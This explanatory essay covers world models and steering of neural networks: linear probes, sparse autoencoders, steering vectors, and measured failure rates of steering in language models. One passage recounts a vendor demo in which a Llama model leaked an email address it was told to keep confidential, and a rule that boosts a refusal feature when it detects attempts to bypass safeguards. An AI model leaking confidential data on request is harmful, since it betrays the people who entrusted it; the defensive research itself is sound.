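# Programming world models through their internal variables, and whether steering can support claims of reliability

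## World models, their internal variables, and how these are read and changed

A world model is a neural network, or part of one, that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state will change. For example, a good world model shown a ball rolling towards the edge of a table predicts that the ball will be in the air a moment later. Companies build world models to generate interactive video, and robotics researchers use them to try out actions before a real robot arm moves. Some of the numbers that such a model computes may represent the ball's speed or position. These representations are the model's internal variables. Some researchers and companies argue that if people could set these variables by name, they could program the model like other software.

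In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality could try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces today's use of "world model" back to him. The term has since spread through robotics, computer vision and video generation, where people apply it to very different systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found "no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is".

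### The loop

Most uses of the term "world model" go back to a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the results of its actions. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such models, describes this framework, in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation. The state is everything true of the world at that moment, including the position and velocity of every object. The observation is only a partial view of the state, such as the pixels of one video frame. A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving, so an agent that needs the speed has to work it out from several frames.

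A world model runs a copy of this loop on its own numbers. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give about the simplest version:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

An encoder turns the observation o at time t into a latent state z, which holds the model's current summary of the environment. This state consists of activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A predictor then uses the latent state and an action a to compute the next latent state, with a hat marking it as a prediction. The action is optional because a model of passively watched video has none to take in. Other designs split the latent state. In the Dreamer family, for instance, one part is a memory carried forward from step to step and another is a random draw (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026, *One Lens, Many Worlds*). Changing a variable in such a model requires knowing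 which part holds it.

To predict more than one step ahead, the model feeds ẑₜ₊₁ back into the predictor in place of a real encoding, and repeats. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Errors build up as the rollout lengthens because no new observations correct it. Maes and colleagues deal with this by executing only the first few actions of a plan, then replanning from a new observation.

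### Models that output pixels, latent states or text

Some world models turn their predictions into pictures. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's model of that name in October, which generates an interactive world with sound in real time. By November Google had opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) calls it a "world model" without qualification. But World Labs classes the previous version, Genie 3, among "renderers", models that produce what a viewer would see and have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Pictures are still useful in practice because they let people see the effect of changing a model's internal variables.

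A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, gives that up. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022 and, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported, has since left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI. A JEPA never has to reproduce the next frame. Its predictor only has to match the encoder's summary of that frame, and training reduces the squared distance between the two:

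prediction error = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder can therefore discard details that are unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the flutter of leaves behind the ball, but it can also discard everything. If it maps every frame to the same vector, prediction becomes trivially perfect, a failure known as representation collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the training objective, which pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Another remedy is to start from an encoder that already works and freeze it. *RoboJEPA* (2026) does this with V-JEPA 2, whose developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then used a small amount of robot data to fit a predictor that takes actions as input.

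Robots can plan with such a model even though it generates no images. The encoder turns a picture of the goal into a latent state, and a search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose rollout ends closest to it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that a JEPA has no readable pixel output, and that ordinary downstream software cannot interpret its vectors. LeCun considers this drawback acceptable because pixel-level reconstruction uses up capacity on lighting and texture. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels are the wrong goal but defends reconstruction as a check on what information the latent state has lost. That seems right for inspection, since researchers without a picture to look at have to read the latent state by other means.

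Whether language models count as world models is disputed. They output text, and nobody built a state into them, but *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats them as a special case of world models, with the state in their activations. Quanta Magazine instead describes their contents as "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. A review of the evidence in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) describes it as uneven across domains. There is also a possibility between these two views. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models reading about objects moved between boxes do not keep a running record of every box, but gather the relevant facts once a question names a box. If this holds generally, a language model may contain no standing variable for a box's contents that anyone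 could set in advance.

### What it takes for a network to have learned a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) tried to put this dispute in a form that an experiment could settle. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner uses a network to turn a camera image of a real living room into motor commands. The question is whether the network contains a floor plan with the robot's position on it.

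Cut the network in two at some layer. The first half, f₁, turns the image x into activations, and the second half, f₂, turns those activations into motor commands. Let φ be the simplification that takes the real room s to a position on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, for example a linear one, that recovers the same position from them:

g(f₁(x)) = φ(s)

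In practice the equality only has to hold approximately. The word "simple" matters more, because without limits on g or φ, any network would qualify. A person should be able to understand the simplification φ, and g should be too weak to perform the network's computation itself.

Li and colleagues then add conditions that rule out uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input. For example, if a network receives a list of a ball's positions, the ball's speed is each position minus the one before, which is a linear function of the input. We therefore learn little about the network by finding speed inside it. A world model is "emergent" if it is also not simply present in the output, since a network trained to report speed will hold speed. It is "causal" if the second half of the network depends on it. It is "local"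 if these conditions hold only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

Their example of a causal model is a single neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the activation at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

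The definition deliberately covers how a network represents a state and leaves out what actions do to that state, so a network can satisfy it without predicting what happens when an object is pushed. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that systems marketed as "world models", including the first Genie, need not contain a world model in their sense. For example, a network can produce convincing video of a falling ball without having an internal variable from which a simple function recovers the ball's speed.

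### Reading a variable

The usual choice for g is a linear probe. Take the activations at one point in the network, for one input, as a list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

reading = w·h + b

To find w and b, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known answers, such as clips of balls with measured speeds, and picks the values that give the smallest error. The network does not change. Suppose h has only two numbers (in a real network it has thousands) and the fitting gives w = (3, 4) and b = 0. For an input that produces h = (1, 1), the probe's output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7.

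Probes with many weights can find patterns in noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, recommends fitting the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels as a baseline. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its original accuracy is little evidence that it found a real pattern.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites h as a longer list of features c, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds h from that list. Its training minimises

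‖h − D(c)‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with c = E(h)

where E and D are its encoder and decoder. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, and λ sets how much that counts. If the training succeeds, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, and people (or other models) name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The names are guesses. SAEs also waste space: in badly tuned ones, Barez and colleagues report, between 10 and 50 per cent of features hardly ever activate.

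### Changing activations

Steering means altering activations while the model runs, with no retraining. In the commonest form, a researcher adds a fixed direction v, the steering vector, at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

One can take v from a probe's weights or from an SAE feature. A popular alternative needs neither. Collect activations for two contrasting sets of inputs, fast balls and slow balls for example, and subtract one average from the other:

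v = mean(h for fast) − mean(h for slow)

Many edits to the activations would make the probe that read 7 read 12 instead. For example, adding 1.25 to the second number is enough, since 4 × 1.25 = 5. The smallest edit is along w, and it equals w multiplied by the wanted change and divided by the squared length of w, which is 3² + 4² = 25. The edit is therefore 5w/25 = (0.6, 0.8), the new activations are (1.6, 1.8), and the probe reads 4.8 + 7.2 = 12.

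Activation patching avoids having to choose a strength, because it copies activations that the model itself produced. The researcher records a "clean" run with, say, a fast ball, then starts a "corrupted" run with a slow one and overwrites the activations at a single place with the recorded ones. Challagundla and colleagues score the result by how much of the difference comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

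If the model predicts that the ball will travel 10 centimetres in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Their software limits scores to between 0 and 1, so a patch that made the model predict 14 centimetres would score 1. This is harmless when locating a variable in a network, but it would hide an overshoot from someone who wants to set the variable precisely.

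### Reading a variable is not the same as showing its use

The edit raises the probe's reading from 7 to 12 by construction, and we can calculate this without running the rest of the model. Suppose the later layers compute their prediction from 4h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in h. This equals 4 − 3 = 1 before the edit and 6.4 − 5.4 = 1 after it. The probe's estimate of the ball's speed is now much higher, but the model's prediction is unchanged. Only a change in later predictions could have shown that the model uses the direction w.

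Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* why real probes have this problem. When activations are split into uncorrelated directions, ordinary least-squares fitting gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Where the activations barely vary, the divisor is close to zero, so a small accidental covariance produces a huge weight. The probe then points largely along directions that the network may not use. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which keeps the divisor away from zero. In the language model Llama-2-7B, their unpenalised probe for people's birth years had the lowest reading error, but swapping activations along it did no better than leaving the model unchanged.

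The same gap appears even when nothing is wrong with the fitting. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on a model's answers. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) could read a hidden map from language models equally well with or without worked examples in the prompt, but removing the map did more damage when the examples were there.

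One way to test whether a model uses a variable is to remove it. In the two-number case, this means subtracting the part of h that lies along w, which leaves (0.16, −0.12) and a reading of zero. If predictions get worse, the model was using something in that direction. If they do not, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

With a world model, the test can cover several time steps. Challagundla and colleagues' software replays a recorded sequence with an edit in place, so a researcher can raise the ball's speed at step five and see where the model puts the ball from step six onwards. If the ball goes further, that is evidence that the edited direction affects the prediction, but it does not show that the direction represents speed alone. Barez and colleagues warn that one edit can change several features at once, or produce the expected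 output through a pathway that normally does something else. If the ball also grew larger, for example, the researcher could not yet use the direction to control speed alone.

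## The argument that setting internal variables would make a model programmable

Engineers repair ordinary software by finding the faulty line and changing it. A neural network has no such line. If a world model makes balls roll too far, its developers usually gather more videos, retrain the model, test it again and hope that nothing else got worse. The alternative is to correct the ball's speed inside the model, and the argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

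1. A model that predicts an environment well must track the variables that matter there, such as a ball's speed.
2. Those variables have a form inside the network that people can find and read.
3. Setting a variable in that form changes the model's predictions as the same change would in the world.
4. Engineers could therefore specify, debug and limit a model's behaviour directly, instead of retraining and hoping.

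Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. They could hold for one network but not another, or for speed but not friction. Some mathematics supports premise 1, but not enough to settle whether it holds for any real network.

### Tracking what matters

Thane Ruthenis made the fullest general case in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a January 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Ruthenis argues that engineers could solve it if they could read and edit an AI's world model, even if the AI's plans and values stayed hidden.

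Ruthenis relies on the Gooder Regulator Theorem to show that an AI would have a world model. The theorem concerns a system that learns from data and must later choose the best action in a situation it only partly observes. According to the theorem, the smallest adequate summary of that data has to keep everything relevant to the choice. A self-driving car, for example, can forget what it learned about aeroplanes overhead, but it has to remember that heavy clouds bring rain, because rain affects visibility and handling.

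The theorem describes an optimal system with a minimal summary, but trained networks are neither optimal nor minimal. The theorem also doesn't specify how the summary is laid out. A compressed file contains a whole document, but nobody could correct the document's third paragraph by changing one byte of the file. Similarly, even a network that must contain the ball's speed might not contain it in a usable form.

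### Finding the variables

Ruthenis has two reasons for expecting a world model to have a usable form. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which useful concepts are largely features of the world rather than of the observer, so different learners should arrive at the same ones. The second is that many parts of an AI, including the planner, would have to draw on its world model, which they could do only if its contents had a stable format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole world model. Ruthenis also expects advanced systems to revise their world models as they run, which would require built-in operations for adding a concept or passing an update on to related ones. Engineers could use these operations too.

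Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models is mixed. ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a language model, can make a model behave as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome when asked about the tower, but the edited model doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Similarly, edits to facts about cheese don't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. Someone who changed a record in a database would expect every query to return the new value. Ruthenis suspects that the models of the time either had a unified world model that researchers had missed or weren't yet capable enough to need one. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since one of the two explanations will fit almost any failed edit.

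In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that an AI may divide up the same world in several ways, and so have several rough matches for one human concept. This is a serious worry for a concept like "human values", and a milder one for physical quantities. For example, a ball has one speed relative to the table and another relative to a moving camera, and a model might represent both. Setting only one would leave the model with two incompatible descriptions of the ball's motion.

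Experiments on actual world models offer some evidence that internal variables can be found. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang fitted linear probes to two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong and could read object positions and scores from both. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that in large video encoders, speed can be read from early layers, but direction of motion only from deeper ones.

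For networks in general, the most optimistic recent case comes from Goodfire, which builds tools for studying and changing AI models. Researchers long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and they trained SAEs to untangle these mixtures. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread this evidence. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, was easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them are. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". If that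 holds for world models, finding a variable will get much easier, though this would not show that setting it has the right effect.

According to the newsletter *TECH-EXTRA*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in May 2026 that the field's leading statistical method recovers the world's true variables only when they follow a bell curve and change gradually. A ball bouncing off a wall breaks the second condition because its velocity changes abruptly. A researcher with labelled clips might still find the ball's speed with a probe, but good predictions don't guarantee that a model's variables are neatly separated.

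### Building the variables in

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, would rather give the latent state a physical meaning during training than look for one afterwards. (The developers of the language model Steerling-8B and the world model PSI also built their controls in from the start.) Let v be a mapping that reads the physical state, here the ball's position and velocity, from the latent state z. Let dyn be the model's own step forward in time and dyn_phys the step that real physics takes. The model is physically interpretable if, for every latent state z,

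v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

Suppose v reads a position of 10 centimetres and a velocity of 5 centimetres per second, and one step lasts a second. According to physics, the ball will be at 15 centimetres after one step. The model must therefore update its latent state to one from which v reads a position of 15 centimetres.

This definition depends on how the state changes, which Li and colleagues' definition of a world model left out. It also comes close to guaranteeing that the model is programmable. Suppose an edit to the latent state makes v read 10 centimetres per second instead of 5. If the equation covers the edited state, v must read 20 after one step, 30 after two, and so on throughout the rollout, because each step starts from a state that the equation also covers. But an edit can produce activations unlike any that the encoder produces, and then the equation need not hold. Even when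 it does hold, the edit could change the ball's colour, which v does not measure.

Peper and colleagues found no existing world model with full physical interpretability, and their four principles are meant to bring models closer to it. The first is to organise the latent space by function. A driving model might have one branch for the motion of the car and its environment, another for how other road users move relative to each other, and a third for everything else that matters. The second is that representations should change when the meaning of a scene changes and stay put when it does not, so dimming the lights should leave the physical branch alone. The third is to train on whatever labels exist, from exact speeds to rough ranges of position. Where labels are rough, a smoothness penalty can help:

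(pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂)²

It is zero for a ball at positions 0, 5 and 10, and 4 for a ball at 0, 5 and 12. The fourth principle is to divide the model's output into parts, which should make large models easier to build and verify.

In principle, engineers could debug a programmable model by checking it against real physics, and could verify physical properties of a whole control system. The evidence so far is what Peper and colleagues call "lightweight validation" on two benchmarks.

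### Ember, Silico and the comparison with software

Goodfire has made the comparison with software most explicitly. In the talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025), a member of Goodfire's technical staff, starts with a common problem: a developer rewrites a prompt because the model ignores one instruction, and the model then ignores another. Goodfire's answer was "neural programming", using Ember, a tool that gave developers access to SAE features inside Llama language models. When Ember launched in December 2024, Goodfire listed applications under the heading "Programming with features". The following year, in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts.

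Bissell demonstrated this by giving a Llama model an email address and telling it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked for it. He found a feature for sensitive information among those active at the word "confidential" and raised it by about 60 per cent, after which the model refused to reveal the address. In another demonstration, a rule monitored the model's beverage feature while it wrote about drinks to go with pizza. When the feature became active, the rule inserted an instruction to recommend Coca-Cola. The rule is an if-statement with an internal variable as its condition, although its action is an ordinary prompt.

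Goodfire also claimed that a rule of this kind made the model much more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, without reducing its performance. The rule turned up a refusal feature whenever it detected such an attempt. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a single refusal in a live demonstration doesn't show how often the method works. The published write-up of Bissell's talk describes software-style guarantees as an "aspiration". Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo interface and API in February 2026, according to the same write-up.

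By then Goodfire's emphasis was shifting. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, its founders explain a move from SAEs to the geometry of latent spaces. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and try again. He wants to observe what a model is learning from each example and correct it along the way. He argues that there is a wide range of approaches between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand, and that nobody is using them.

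McGrath's toy example is a model that learns mathematics from text written in pirate-speak, and so also learns to talk like a pirate. SAE features can separate the mathematics from the pirate-speak, and a suitable algorithm would keep only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate directions from each update fails because the model learns to talk like a pirate in another way. This proposal uses features to guide training, whereas the original argument was that setting variables in a finished model might avoid retraining.

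Goodfire keeps the software comparison in its slogan for Ember's successor, Silico, *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The research firm Verdantix describes it as a tool for inspecting networks, diagnosing undesired behaviour and making targeted improvements. Goodfire's *Robotics & Vision* page comes closer to the argument's conclusion. It offers robotics companies a way to "Fix physical behavior without retraining" by steering between patterns that the robot's controller has learned. But the page's two case studies are diagnoses. In a robotics model, Goodfire located a bottleneck midway through the network, found that the model was not using many earlier frames, and proposed corrections. In a model trained on heart ultrasound videos, it found that electrocardiogram signals had leaked into the training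 pipeline.

World Mechanics (2026), a newer company, announced its launch and $30 million in funding on 9 December. It works specifically on models of the physical world. Its stated aim is to "reverse engineer" them, so it starts by inspecting models rather than setting their variables.

Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, objects that tools like these add precision to alchemy. An alchemist with better scales can follow a recipe more exactly but still has no theory of which recipes will work, and a developer who can turn a feature up by exactly 60 per cent may be in the same position. In a partial reply, McGrath's essay argues that developers can already detect and shape broad traits such as caution without understanding the whole network, and that every attempt tests their understanding because training either produces the desired result or does not. But he also says that a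 deeper understanding of why the techniques work is still missing. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, called intervention "crude" and "not precise" in Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* (2025), so the company and its critic hold similar views of the current tools. Bereska's comparison also allows for progress, since better scales helped alchemy become chemistry.

### Five tests of control

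A model is programmable if it passes five tests. Suppose a ball is rolling across a table at a steady speed, and someone doubles that speed inside the model.

| Test | What it requires | In the case of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | People can read the variable from the activations | A probe gives the ball's actual speed |
| Effect | Setting the variable moves the output by the right amount | The ball covers twice the distance in the same time |
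| Specificity | Nothing else moves | The ball keeps its colour |
| Persistence | The change lasts through a rollout | The ball is still moving at the new speed many steps later |
| Generality | The control holds in new conditions | The same edit works in a new scene |

The right amount depends on the physics. If friction slows the ball at a constant rate a, a ball with starting speed v stops after a distance of v²/2a. Doubling its speed should then quadruple that distance, and a model that only doubled the distance would fail the test of effect. Specificity covers only the things that a real change in speed would leave alone. A faster ball also reaches the edge of the table sooner and may look more blurred, so these changes don't violate specificity.

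Physical variables make the test of effect unusually strict because they have units. In one of Bissell's demonstrations, turning up an "opening mouth" feature in an image model made a lion's mouth open wider. The effect was graded, but nobody can say how wide the mouth should be at a given setting. For a physical variable such as a ball's speed, anyone can calculate the correct result and measure the error.

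Peper and colleagues' principle about when representations should change is a precursor to the tests of effect and specificity. However, they alter the picture and check the latent state, whereas testing control requires altering the latent state and checking the prediction.

### Diagnosing, nudging and guaranteeing

How much of this a tool has to pass depends on its use. Someone diagnosing a fault mainly needs readability and an independent way to confirm the cause. For example, once Goodfire suspected that electrocardiogram signals had leaked into the heart model's training, the developers could check the pipeline for them. If the suspicion had been wrong, they would have lost some time.

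To nudge an output, an edit must push it in the right direction often enough to be useful, with side effects the user can tolerate. A user moving a lion around a picture sees at once when an edit goes wrong and can undo it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned towards practical uses of this sort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. Diagnosis and nudging do not require an understanding of the whole network.

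Guaranteeing behaviour is much harder. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robot arm will never exceed a certain speed near a person, because engineers have set a limit inside its world model. The limit must hold over long rollouts and in unfamiliar rooms, without disturbing the model's estimate of where the person is. If it fails, there may be no one able to undo the edit. This use needs all five tests, with failure rates measured under stated conditions.

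Goodfire's long-term ambition is of this kind. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026) describes the company's mission as being able to "specify exactly how AI behaves", including in new contexts. It also reports that interpretability-guided training halved one language model's hallucinations. That is a large improvement, but a guarantee would also have to cover the hallucinations that remain.

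## Steering in language models and how often it works

Language models have the longest record of steering measurements. Researchers have tested steering on hundreds of concepts, mostly in small open models whose activations anyone can read and change. Their results include failure rates and measurements of side effects. A guarantee would need these numbers, which a demonstration does not provide.

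### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors had substantial limitations even on inputs like those used to make them. For some concepts, accidental biases accounted for much of a vector's effect on a given input. Vectors often worked on new prompts, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change in the prompt's wording.

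*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counted how often steering failed in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the answer that matches the behaviour. The steering vector was the average difference in activations between matching and non-matching answers, calculated the same way as for fast and slow balls.

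Before a language model chooses an answer, it gives each option a score, called a logit. Braun and colleagues took the gap between the logits of the matching and non-matching answers and measured how steering changed it:

effect = gap with steering − gap without steering

If the gap is 1.0 without steering and 0.4 with it, the effect is −0.6. The vector made the honest answer less likely, but the model may still give it.

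The vectors came from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. All seven types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others. But for about a third of inputs the effect was negative, meaning that the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. This share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliably steered behaviour to 50 per cent for the least. The average can be positive despite these failures, since effects of +3, +1 and −1 average +1. In a world model, an equally unreliable edit meant to speed up a ball would slow it down about a third of the time.

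The vectors for a single behaviour also pointed in different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors made from the same questions with different types of prompt. Sampling noise doesn't explain this spread, because with a few hundred training examples a given type of prompt produces almost the same vector every time. Yet the vectors performed similarly. If several directions all make a model somewhat more honest, it is hard to call any one of them the model's honesty variable.

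### Averaging differences that disagree

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. It is more consistent when the training pairs give similar differences. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, and three training pairs for honesty give the differences (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or higher with each of them, so adding it does roughly the right thing to all three inputs.

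Now suppose the differences for humour are (6, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0). Their average is (1, 1), which matches none of them. Adding this average moves an input that needs (6, 0) one unit in the right direction and one unit sideways, and it moves an input that needs (−3, 0) one unit in the wrong direction. Increasing the strength doesn't fix this. At six times the strength, the first input moves the full six units it needs but also six units sideways, and the second moves six units in the wrong direction.

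Braun and colleagues found this pattern in the real activations. Where the individual differences lined up with the steering vector, steering had larger effects and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. For the least steerable behaviours, many of the differences were close to perpendicular to the vector. How well the activations separated also predicted how well steering worked. When they projected the activations onto the line between the two averages, the matching and non-matching answers formed separate clusters for steerable behaviours and overlapped for the others.

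Braun (2025), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which became public in February 2026, extends this work and attributes the unreliability to the use of one fixed vector, which is too simple if the model represents the behaviour non-linearly. Braun proposes the agreement among training differences as a practical diagnostic, which needs only the data used to build the vector. However, it applies to a behaviour as a whole and doesn't identify the inputs on which steering will fail. The evidence is also limited to one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions.

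Steering a physical variable could fail in the same way. A network might represent the speed of a rolling ball along one direction and the speed of a falling ball along another, or spread one quantity over many dimensions, as some video models do with direction of motion. A vector averaged over all the clips would then fit few of them.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

People can also change a language model's behaviour by asking it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the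 three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three marks is zero, so a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the bridge scores zero. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which was placed before the user's instruction. The steering methods had an advantage because their strength was tuned separately for each concept. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

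| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that trains edits to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
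| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting also benefited most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to almost 1.1 on the 9B, while ReFT-r1 did slightly worse on the larger one.

The linear probe's results are the most relevant to programmable models. The probe detected concepts about as well as any method in the comparison but steered worse than nearly all of them, so it passed the readability test and failed the effect test. SAE features showed the same gap. When Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they detected a concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

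Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most SAE features either respond to a concept in the text the model reads or promote it in the text the model writes, and only a few do both. A feature that activates on every mention of a bridge may therefore do little to make the model write about bridges. Choosing features for their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score on Gemma 2 9B.

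Poor labels were part of the problem too, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them to the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, their features scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still lower than prompting. They nevertheless describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model, which they say makes it less useful in production.

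Jørgensen and Hansen also note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair to steering, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to mention bridges. It matters more for world models, since one that takes only video frames and robot actions can't be given written instructions. Steering would have fewer alternatives there, although a user could still edit the frames or retrain the model.

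*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) identifies other weaknesses in *AxBench*. The benchmark's concepts come from SAE features and are often very narrow, and Wu and colleagues sampled its instructions from a general collection instead of writing them to test each concept. Better concepts might change the ranking, but they seem unlikely to make the linear probe competitive with prompting, since its steering score was about a ninth of prompting's.

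### Steering that imitates a prompt

The gap has since narrowed. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other at every token (a word or piece of a word). The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token.

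Their method lets the activations h at each token determine the amount:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b form a small probe. If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, a token with activations (1, 1) gives 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so it receives twice the vector. A token with activations (0.5, 0.5) gives 1.5 + 2 − 5 = −1.5, and the method leaves it unchanged because the result is negative. In the best version, A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte made such an edit at every layer and trained all the edits together to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused.

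On *AxBench* data from one layer of each model, A-PSR outscored prompting by 1.120 to 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B and by 0.871 to 0.731 on Gemma 2 2B. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. Steering did worse than prompting on instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections. Gemma 2 9B followed 11 per cent of these with neither steering nor a prompt, 72 per cent with the best steering method, 86 per cent with a prompt, and 93 per cent with steering and a prompt together.

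This is real progress, but it is odd support for programmable models, because A-PSR copies what a prompt does, using a separate vector and probe at each layer. Heyman and Vandeputte found instructions that a single direction per layer could not reproduce at all, and they did not find one place in the network where the concept could be set.

Prompting doesn't always outperform steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) describes a method that beat every rival activation steering method in all 12 test settings. Prompting did better on *AxBench*, but the new method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Steering may be most likely to beat prompting on broad traits, which are harder to specify in an instruction than topics are.

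### What else changes

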